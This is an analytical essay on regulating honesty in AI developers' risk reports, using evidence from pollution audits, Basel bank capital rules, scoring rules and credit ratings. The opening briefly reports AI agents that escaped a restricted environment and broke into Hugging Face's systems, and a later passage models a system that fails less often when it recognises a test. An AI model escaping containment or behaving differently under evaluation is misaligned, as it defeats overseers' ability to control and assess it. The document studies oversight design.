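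Under existing reporting rules, developers can still be worse off for being candid. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test, after escaping from a restricted computing environment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three of the categories require actual harm to people or property, and the fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

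Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. They also point out that if companies must report only when they carry out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous.

Banks that look for money laundering have a similar incentive. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that share warnings about suspicious transactions. All of them benefit from better detection, but a bank that raises an alarm can bring a costly investigation on itself, so it underreports. In simulations with artificial data, welfare reached 54% of the best attainable level with no sharing, only 56% with mandatory sharing, and 87% when banks were rewarded for warnings that later proved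 accurate.

### Leniency for developers that confess

An overseer can also encourage companies to report their own violations by reducing the penalty for those that do. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose the fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A company that stays silent expects to pay $2 million, so it will report its violation if the penalty for doing so is slightly less. A company deciding whether to break the law still expects to pay about $2 million, but the overseer no longer has to investigate companies that report themselves.

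For an AI developer, the violation might be a published assessment that left out a bad result. When fines are small, a reduced penalty gives the developer little reason to confess. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $100,000. The penalty for confessing would have to be lower than that, and the company would save at most $100,000 by coming forward. It may lose much more if the confession prompts officials to restrict its model.

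Forfeiture makes this worse. If a developer that is caught would forfeit a $50 million gain and pay a $1 million fine, and the chance of detection is 50%, staying silent costs it $25.5 million on average. To get a confession, officials would have to let it keep about half of the gain. Such a deal may be worthwhile if the hidden result is dangerous, but it can't deter the lie, which was already profitable at that rate of detection.

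A confession also has to come early to be worth much. If a company waits until a whistleblower has gone to the press, the chance of detection is already close to 100%, so there is little reason to reduce the penalty. Arnold and Llerena also suggest protecting companies that find problems by letting them combine and anonymize some of their reports. Officials would still learn what went wrong, but couldn't penalize a particular company for looking.

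### Audits compared with discounts

A uniform discount applies equally to honest and strategic developers. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of both and a lean of −4, the overseer's single mark-up was wrong for everyone. If audits raise the lying cost for strategic developers from 1 to 4, the figures change as follows.

| | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Points the overseer adds to every report | 1.33 | 0.44 |
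| Strategic developers understate by | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| Error for each group, in points | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| What an honest developer would gain by starting to shade | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Audits help honest developers by reducing the mark-up the overseer needs to apply to reported risks. Honest reports then lose less credibility, and honest developers are less tempted to understate risks as others do. Audits also let the overseer treat developers differently if it finds that one's reports are accurate and another's are 3 points low.

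Discounting a company's risk assessment costs almost nothing, whereas auditing it can cost both the regulator and the company a great deal. The auditor must also be honest, which is doubtful if they depend on the company for work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to file yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as is also common in finance and in reviews of AI models. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

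The written rules were strict. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors apparently didn't always take the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose about half for four changes:

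- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

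Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. This table shows the results for particulates, a form of air pollution.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

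Under the old system, most reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect from people who need only to pass. True readings were much more spread out, and some were far lower than the auditors had reported. No uniform discount could have corrected this. If the regulator had added 35% to every reading, it would have failed all the plants reported just below the limit, including many that complied.

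Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated effect depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

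The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Those plants probably responded to accurate reports because they expected serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

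The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because all the selected plants received the whole package. Tying pay to accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when this began at the start of the second year, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped. Auditors who had recently faced one became more accurate at plants in the old system as well, perhaps because they realized that someone could check them there too.

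Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. With higher pay but no back-checks, an auditor could keep the money and invent the readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants could still choose their auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than the work cost, they would still have a reason to skip measurements.

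By a tentative estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*) and required checks on their accuracy (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*). The trial lasted only two years, so it doesn't show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

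### Models of AI auditing

Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, but AI auditors may first have to develop their methods. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask what would persuade them to invest in doing so. In their model, a good auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of profit by investing in better methods, while a poor auditor detects nothing and breaks even. AI companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work.

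A government might offer auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. In the model, this fails because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the auditor collects no bounties and can't recover its investment. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to taking risks.

Bova et al. find that it works better to pay every auditor and take the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behavior. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose clients behave safely makes 0.2, while a poor auditor makes nothing because its clients take risks and it loses the payment. This requires the government to discover what the auditor missed, for example by tracking AI incidents. Even then, some auditors in the model remain poor, and good ones can slow companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed.

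*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines the rule that the audit enforces. It considers a regulator that can test what an AI service does but can't look inside it. A company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a license whose value depends on the test results. Ideally, companies that break the rules would expect to lose money and stay out, while those that comply would expect a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if any random mixture of failing services also fails and a technical condition on borderline cases holds.

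Many checklists don't meet this condition. Suppose a service must score more than 65 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 90 and 50, another scores 50 and 90, and both fail. A company that sends half of its users' requests to each model averages 70 on both tests and passes without improving either model. If the regulator sets stricter rules to exclude the mixture, it also excludes a company with a single model that scores 70 on both. Frontier AI assessments cover several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they could face the same problem if regulators use a separate threshold for each.

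### When the auditor can't measure the risk

In Gujarat, a back-checker could take the same reading at the same chimney a few days later. No instrument measures the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an auditor may miss a false report or wrongly condemn an honest one. Let e be the chance that it condemns an honest report. An honest developer then expects to pay eF, and if a liar keeps its gain, the truth pays only if:

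(p − e)F ≥ G

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by lying, and the fine for a report judged false is $300 million. If the auditor penalizes 60% of false reports and 50% of honest ones, the expected fine is $180 million for a liar and $150 million for an honest developer. The $30 million difference is too small to deter lying, though the 60% detection rate would be enough if the auditor never penalized honest reports. A large enough fine would deter lying, but honest companies would also pay more, and some might leave the market. If the auditor can't tell true reports from false ones at all, no fine will deter lying.

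Bova and colleagues note that audits providing direct evidence of an AI system's dangers are the most expensive kind and probably require talent and experience like that of the leading AI companies. Until such audits exist, an overseer can focus on claims that an outsider can check, such as whether a developer ran a test, how many times, and whether the published result matches the log.

An auditor can also catch a lie without knowing the true risk, because internal messages, drafts and staff interviews can show what the developer believed. An email in which a safety team estimates the risk at 60 would be strong evidence that a published figure of 30 was dishonest, even if both figures later turned out to be wrong.

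A company that expects auditors to read its records may put fewer doubts in writing, or avoid tests whose results it would have to disclose. Its reports could then be sincere but poorly informed. A penalty for false statements can't prevent this, so the overseer would also have to require a minimum set of tests and written records of the results.

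## Checking reports against outcomes, and the record of banks' risk models

An auditor looks for evidence that a report was false when the developer wrote it. An overseer can also wait and compare the report with what happens. If a developer keeps reporting low risk and keeps having accidents, the overseer can trust its next report less without proving that anyone lied.

A fixed adjustment stays the same whether the company's earlier reports were accurate or far too low. If the adjustment depends on the record, understating risk now leads to a larger mark-up later. Suppose a company saves one dollar this year by understating its risk, and the overseer takes back r dollars on average in later years, after outcomes have shown that the report was too low. If a dollar is worth v₀ to the company now and v₁ later, understating pays when:

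v₀ > r × v₁

With a fixed adjustment, r is zero, so only other deterrents, such as fines or conscience, keep the company honest. A record-based adjustment raises r only if outcomes reveal the error. Even then, a company that badly needs money now may understate its risk. Bank regulators have used record-based adjustments since the late 1990s, and economists have studied the results in detail.

### How the Basel multiplier worked

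Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, shareholders' funds that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards, allowed large banks to calculate how much they needed with their own models. Each bank reports its Value-at-Risk (VaR), a loss it should exceed on only 1% of days.

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors compare this figure with the bank's actual results over the past year, about 250 trading days. Each day with a loss larger than the figure counts as an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three a year. The bank must hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and its average VaR over the past 60 days times a multiplier. The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions.

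| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if VaR covers 99% of days, as it should | Probability if VaR covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |

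The last two columns show why the Committee didn't use a single pass mark. If supervisors treated five exceptions as proof of a bad model, they would reject about 11% of accurate models and still accept 13% of those that cover only 97% of days. In the yellow zone, the multiplier therefore rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, it rises almost automatically, and the supervisor can forbid the bank to use its model.

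Suppose a bank's true one-day VaR is $50 million. The capital rules use a ten-day VaR, which banks usually estimate by multiplying the one-day figure by √10, giving $158 million. With a multiplier of 3, the bank must hold $474 million in capital. If it reports a one-day VaR of $40 million instead, its requirement falls by $95 million, to $379 million.

If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed $40 million on about 3% of days, or eight days a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75. Suppose for simplicity that the new multiplier applies for the whole of the next year and the bank then reports honestly. It must hold $593 million, $119 million more than if it had been honest all along. Understating therefore works like a loan from the regulator, with r equal to 119/95, or 1.25. The bank gains if a dollar of capital this year is worth more to it than $1.25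 of capital next year. It also has about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone, in which case it needs no extra capital next year.

A bank that understates every year does better still. The table assumes normally distributed results and a supervisor who always applies the higher multiplier.

| VaR understated by | Reported one-day VaR | Average multiplier | Average capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
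| 0% | $50.0 million | 3.05 | $482 million |
| 12% | $44.1 million | 3.32 | $464 million |
| 19% | $40.4 million | 3.63 | $464 million |
| 29% | $35.4 million | 3.94 | $441 million |

The multiplier cancels most, but never all, of what the bank saves. The Committee chose the increases to bring an inaccurate model back up to the 99% standard, so they correct the capital requirement without adding a penalty. Since the multiplier stops at 4, it can't make up for a VaR that is more than 25% too low. The scrutiny that comes with the yellow zone and the threat of losing permission to use its model deter a bank from understating its VaR further.

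The Basel Committee has since replaced these rules with a standard based on expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when losses exceed VaR. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the count of exceptions, with a multiplier that runs from 1.5 to 2, the same proportional increase as before.

Countries have been slow to adopt the new standard. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that in June the European Commission postponed it to the end of 2029, subject to a six-month veto period. In March 2026, American regulators proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Under that proposal, banks would use a standard formula by default and would need permission for each trading desk where they wanted to use their own models (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III endgame evolution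 banking agencies propose major capital overhaul again* (2026)). Some banks already under the new rules, including Bank of Montreal and UBS, have chosen the standard formula over their own models (Wood's *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (2026)).

### Banks that reported too much risk

Early evidence suggested that banks were too cautious. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The paper estimates that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

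Overstating VaR was expensive, because a 50% overstatement requires a bank to hold 50% more capital. Perignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to extreme caution. They also think banks underestimated diversification, the tendency of losses in one part of the business to coincide with gains in another. A bank that adds up the VaRs of its trading desks assumes that all the desks will have a terrible day at once. A bank could make this modeling error without any strategic purpose.

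Either way, a regulator who assumed that banks hide risk and marked up these reports would have made them less accurate.

### Banks that reported too little

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found the opposite problem at banks that were short of capital. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period. The average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

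Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average, because a surge in exceptions during a financial crisis could simply mean that markets surprised everyone. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' funds as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. A bank in trouble may also take more risk, but if it reported honestly, it would raise its VaR to match and still have exceptions on 1% of days. By a rough estimate, the banks with low equity understated their VaR by about 20%.

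The pattern was strongest when the financial system was under stress, so reported risk was least reliable when regulators most needed it. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same drop in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions.

Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters could expect to be in the yellow zone and face its extra scrutiny anyway, so they had less to lose from another exception. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The yellow group had only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent exceptions may just have a bad model. In the study's favor, there was no similar jump at artificial boundaries elsewhere on the scale.

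A bigger weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the crisis. Outside the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, Begley and colleagues could not distinguish the link between low equity and exceptions from zero once they controlled for differences between banks and quarters. Their results are therefore weak evidence about banks in ordinary years, though they are good evidence about banks in a crisis.

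### How a bank can lower its figure without breaking a rule

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, looked inside the models. They studied 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded three choices that the rules left open:

- **Simulation method.** A bank can replay past market movements or use Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported VaRs at least 10% higher.
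- **Time horizon.** A bank can calculate the ten-day VaR directly or scale up a one-day figure. Scaling up went with a VaR at least 13% higher.
- **Past data.** The rules require at least one year of data. Banks that used more reported VaRs about 50% higher.

The last figure is the least certain. Only one bank changed how much data it used, so the figure comes mostly from comparing different banks, which may also differ in other ways.

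Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the more conservative choices. Outside crises, the looser choices rarely led to a higher multiplier. Banks averaged only 0.35 exceptions per quarter, and a bank needs five in a year to leave the green zone, so a typical bank could lower its reported VaR considerably without a penalty. The lower VaRs weren't necessarily too low, because exceptions were so rare in calm years that many of the looser models were probably still cautious. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the later version of the study, provides stronger evidence of a problem. Banks that used a softer simulation method reported less market risk than others but actually had more.

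SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom over their testing methods. One remedy is to require approval before they change a method. Banks already need approval for major changes to their risk models. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 approved changes, about 60% of which lowered the bank's capital requirement. Banks with low equity were no more likely than others to have such a change approved. That could be because supervisors rejected their applications, but the data don't include rejections.

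### When caution pays and when understatement does

The studies are consistent with each other if banks weigh the value of capital today against its value later. In ordinary years a bank can raise capital cheaply, so v₀ is close to v₁ and saving capital now isn't worth the higher multiplier and extra scrutiny later. When a bank is short of capital, and especially when every bank is, v₀ rises far above v₁, and a bank that may not survive the year has little reason to worry about next year's multiplier.

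The same bank can have few exceptions in one period and many in another. Bank of Montreal was one of the six Canadian banks that had two exceptions in total in the earlier study. In Begley and colleagues' data, which include the crisis, it had about 25 exceptions in 37 quarters. Turbulent markets may explain much of that change, but an overseer who judged the bank by its earlier record would have expected almost no exceptions.

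Begley and colleagues suggest making the penalty larger when capital is scarce. They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, since a shock that surprises every bank is weak evidence about any one bank's honesty. An overseer of AI companies could do the same, and penalize errors more heavily in reports that a developer files when it has most to gain from using up its credibility, such as just before a major release or a stock offering.

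### Proper scoring rules

Basel's count of exceptions penalizes a bank for reporting too little risk, but not for reporting too much. A proper scoring rule penalizes errors in both directions, so a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes.

The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier score. Let m be the reported probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (m − y)². If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

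p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (m − p)²

The developer can't change the term p(1 − p), and (m − p)² is smallest when m = p. If the true probability is 30%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting 10% or 50%.

Other rules that look reasonable can reward dishonest reports. If the penalty is the absolute difference between m and y, and the true probability is 30%, the average penalty is 0.42 for an honest report but only 0.30 for a report of zero. Every developer that thought an event less likely than not would therefore report a probability of zero.

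A scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only if the developer has no other stake in its report. Suppose a developer also loses g × m from reporting a probability of m, because a higher figure brings restrictions, and the overseer multiplies the score by λ. The best report is then:

m = p − g/(2λ)

This is the earlier result for a developer that always wants a lower figure, with a lying cost of 2λ. The developer understates the probability by five percentage points if λ is ten times g, and by half a point if λ is 100 times g. No finite penalty eliminates the distortion, because a small enough understatement gains the developer more than it adds to the expected penalty.

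deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes using a quadratic score to regulate how companies deploy AI. In this scheme a company declares what it will use a system for, and an auditor tests the system on that mix of tasks. Suppose 60% of the real work is coding, where the system fails 2% of the time, and 40% is medical advice, where it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5.2%, just above a limit of 5%. If the company declares 95% coding and 5% medical advice, the auditor will find a failure rate of about 2.4%.

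The regulator later compares the declaration with the system's actual use. The false declaration adds 0.35² + 0.35², or 0.245, to the expected score. If the certificate is worth 1 to the company and λ is 5, lying raises the expected penalty by about 1.2, which is more than the company gains from the certificate.

deVadoss tested the idea in 500 simulated cases, again with a certificate worth 1.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Cases in which honesty was the company's best policy | Chance of certifying a system that should fail |
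|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 46% |
| 1 | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2% |

With λ at 10, companies still distorted their declarations in 12% of cases, but too slightly to affect many certificates, so a regulator may not need complete honesty. The simulations assume that the regulator can see how customers actually use the system, which would require records from cloud providers or app stores. The simulations involve no real companies or AI systems.

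### Why catastrophes are too rare to score

Banks and deployed AI systems produce outcomes every day. But a catastrophe might never happen in the time an overseer has to judge a developer's reports, and the lack of one is weak evidence that the reports are accurate.

Suppose a developer reports that its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a skeptic thinks the chance is 1%. After n model-years without a catastrophe (one model in use for one year is one model-year), the evidence favors the developer's figure by:

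(0.999/0.99)ⁿ to 1

| Model-years without a catastrophe | Odds in favor of 0.1% over 1% | Chance of this record if the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.5 to 1 | 37% |
| 331 | 20 to 1 | 4% |

An overseer who initially considered the two figures equally likely would need about 330 model-years to become 95% confident in the lower one, or 33 years with ten models in use at a time. The calculation also assumes that every model-year carries the same risk, but developers replace their models within months, and the new ones may be more dangerous.

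A catastrophe would favor the skeptic's figure by 10 to 1, but waiting for one defeats the purpose of the report.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year and the overseer charges a developer $1 billion times its Brier score each year. In a year without a catastrophe, an honest developer pays $100,000 and one that reports 0.1% pays $1,000. The dishonest developer therefore pays less in 99 years out of 100. It pays about $18 million more if a catastrophe happens, but lying raises its average charge by only $81,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company with a profitable model to sell.

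The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes confident errors more heavily. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the same $1 billion scale, the lie would cost an average of $14 million a year. This cost comes from an extra $2.3 billion that the developer would owe after a catastrophe, when it might well be bankrupt. In the earlier formula, r is close to zero for catastrophic risk, because outcomes rarely reveal an error and the developer may be unable to pay when they do.

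### What an overseer could score instead

An overseer can score forecasts of more frequent events. Before an independent body tests a model, the developer could state the probability that the model will complete a task, such as a simulated attack on a company network. If the developer says 10% and the true rate is 30%, the results of about 20 independent attempts would usually favor the true figure by at least 20 to 1. The forecast would also make it harder to hide bad results, because a developer that had already run similar tests would have to reflect those results in its forecast or accept a worse score.

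But the developer can influence these results. It might train the model to do badly on the kind of task in the test, or the model might recognize the test and behave differently. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 6% of the time in real use, above the 5% limit, but 60% less often when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every test, it has a 74% chance of wrongly passing. That chance drops to 0.2% if the auditor secretly selects a random sample of real tasks in advance and judges them afterward. This method works for ordinary failures, but an auditor couldn't let a model carry out real cyberattacks to measure how often it succeeds.

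Claims about safeguards are also easy to score. Anthropic reported that its new filter for Fable 5 blocked a jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, which outsiders could check with a few hundred attempts. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 3% one is the same statistical problem as judging a bank's VaR from 250 trading days, with similar error rates. But attackers look for the attempts that work, so a filter's performance on a fixed set of attempts may not predict well how it will do against next month's attacks.

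Incident rates come closer to measuring real harm. A developer could forecast how many security incidents of a certain kind its model will cause in the next quarter. But the developer often counts the incidents itself and can lower the count by monitoring less, whereas a bank can't easily hide a trading loss from its accounts. Even a real drop in incidents can leave the overall result worse. In a simulation by deVadoss, replacing a deteriorating AI system with a costly human fallback reduced failures from 100 to 84 but raised the total cost from 100 to 119.

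Near misses are more common than catastrophes and more closely related to them than most incidents are. Suppose one near miss in 100 would have become a catastrophe with worse luck. A 1% annual risk of catastrophe then implies about one near miss a year, and a 0.1% risk implies one every ten years. Just over three model-years without a near miss would favor the lower figure by 20 to 1, while reaching the same odds from catastrophes alone would take about 330 model-years without one.

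The weak point in estimating catastrophic risk from near misses is the assumed share of them that lead to catastrophe. If a model has one near miss a year, a skeptic who believes that one in 100 leads to catastrophe will put the annual risk at 1%, while a developer that believes it is one in 1,000 will put it at 0.1%. They can agree on the number of near misses and still disagree about the risk, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to show who is right. Penalties for near misses would also give developers a reason not to report them.

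A developer with an excellent record on all these forecasts could still understate the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can score that estimate against outcomes. An overseer can limit this by asking the developer to break the estimate into parts. For example, a developer might arrive at 0.1% by assuming five serious attempts at misuse a year, a 2% chance that each gets past the safeguards, and a 1% chance that an attempt that gets past them causes a catastrophe. The overseer could check the first two figures against experience within a few years. A developer that wanted to understate the risk would then have to do most of it in the third figure, which other experts could challenge directly.

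## Reviewers the developer pays or admits, and the record of credit ratings

When nobody can check an estimate against outcomes, an overseer can at least ask another expert to examine it. But an outsider can study an unreleased AI model only if the developer gives them access. The developer usually decides who gets access, what they see and how much they may publish, and sometimes pays them. Companies that issue bonds have had much the same relationship with credit rating agencies for half a century, and economists have measured its effect on the ratings.

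### How issuers came to buy their own grades

A credit rating is a letter grade for the chance that a borrower will repay a bond, from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to sell their ratings to investors, but from 1970 they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. An issuer can consult several agencies and hire the one that offers the best grade.

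Governments made credit ratings more important by writing them into regulations. American bank regulators restricted banks' holdings of speculative bonds in the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A high rating then helped an issuer even if no investor believed it.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled an agency that collects its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating. An agency that finds a bond to be bad can lose the fee or inflate the grade and risk its reputation. In simplified form, inflating pays when:

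fee > q × R

Here q is the chance that a default exposes the inflated grade, and R is the future profit that the agency would then lose. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and R is $20 million. If q is 5%, the agency expects to lose $1 million by inflating the grade, so it stays honest. In a boom, when few bonds default, q might fall to 2%. The expected loss is then $400,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency inflates. Agencies are also more likely to inflate grades when many investors take ratings at face value, because an issuer can sell those investors overpriced bonds and pay the agency more for the grade. Bolton and colleagues found that competition between agencies can make matters worse by giving issuers more ratings to choose from.

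Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In the model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), issuers see several unbiased ratings and publish the most favorable. The formula for a developer that publishes its best test result gives the size of the effect. If two agencies' estimates of a simple bond are typically off by 1 point on a 100-point risk scale, the lower one understates the risk by about 0.6 points on average, which hardly justifies paying for a second rating. For a complex bond, where the estimates are typically off by 10 points, the lower one is 5.6 points too low on average. Frontier AI models are surely at the complex end. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but might also cause the market for ratings to collapse.

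Both models depend on investors who trust ratings too much. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) assumed fully rational investors and found that rules tied to grades can still corrupt ratings. If a AAA grade brings a large enough regulatory advantage, the agency makes more money by selling access to the lighter rules than by investigating bonds, so it stops investigating. A smaller advantage can make ratings more or less informative, but it always increases the number of highly rated bonds. An AI regulator that waived its own checks for any model with a favorable outside review would create the same kind of demand for favorable reviews.

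### What paying and competing did to ratings

Moody's began charging bond issuers about four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for the bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, which were those from weaker issuers or issuers likely to pay high fees.

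That last detail makes it hard to attribute the increase to something else that happened in 1974. The comparison can't show which agency had been right, though, because S&P might have been too harsh before the switch.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, as a competitor to Moody's and S&P. Fitch gained market share from the 1990s on, by different amounts in different industries. Where its share was one standard deviation higher, ratings from Moody's and S&P were between a tenth and a half of a notch higher (a notch is one step, such as A to A+). These ratings also predicted defaults less well and tracked bond yields less closely.

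Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Competition raised standards in at least one case. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market A.M. Best had dominated, S&P required more than A.M. Best did for an equivalent grade. Insurers that were better than average for their existing grade hired S&P to prove it. A strict AI reviewer might attract careful developers in the same way, if customers or officials could tell a strict review from a lenient one.

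The worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on them in layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, so the top one can earn a AAA grade even if the underlying assets are risky. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared the size of the AAA layer that one leading agency approved with the size its own model supported. The agency frequently approved a larger layer than the model supported, and the usual determinants of credit quality didn't explain these adjustments. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs that had done worst in the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down.

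A uniform discount would have served investors badly here, because the distortion was greatest in the weakest deals. But Griffin and Tang could measure the difference the analysts' judgment made, because the agency's model showed what the grade would have been without it. An AI risk rating also combines test results with judgment, but there is usually no record of what the rating would have been on the test results alone.

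### Punishing only the optimistic errors

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to make the rating agencies more careful. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue an agency over its ratings and gave the SEC more power to penalize it. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found that, other things being equal, the odds of a bond receiving a speculative grade rose by about a fifth.

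Dimitrov and colleagues also found that the lower ratings were less accurate, whereas a correction of earlier inflation should have made them more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that did not default, and investors learned less from their downgrades than before.

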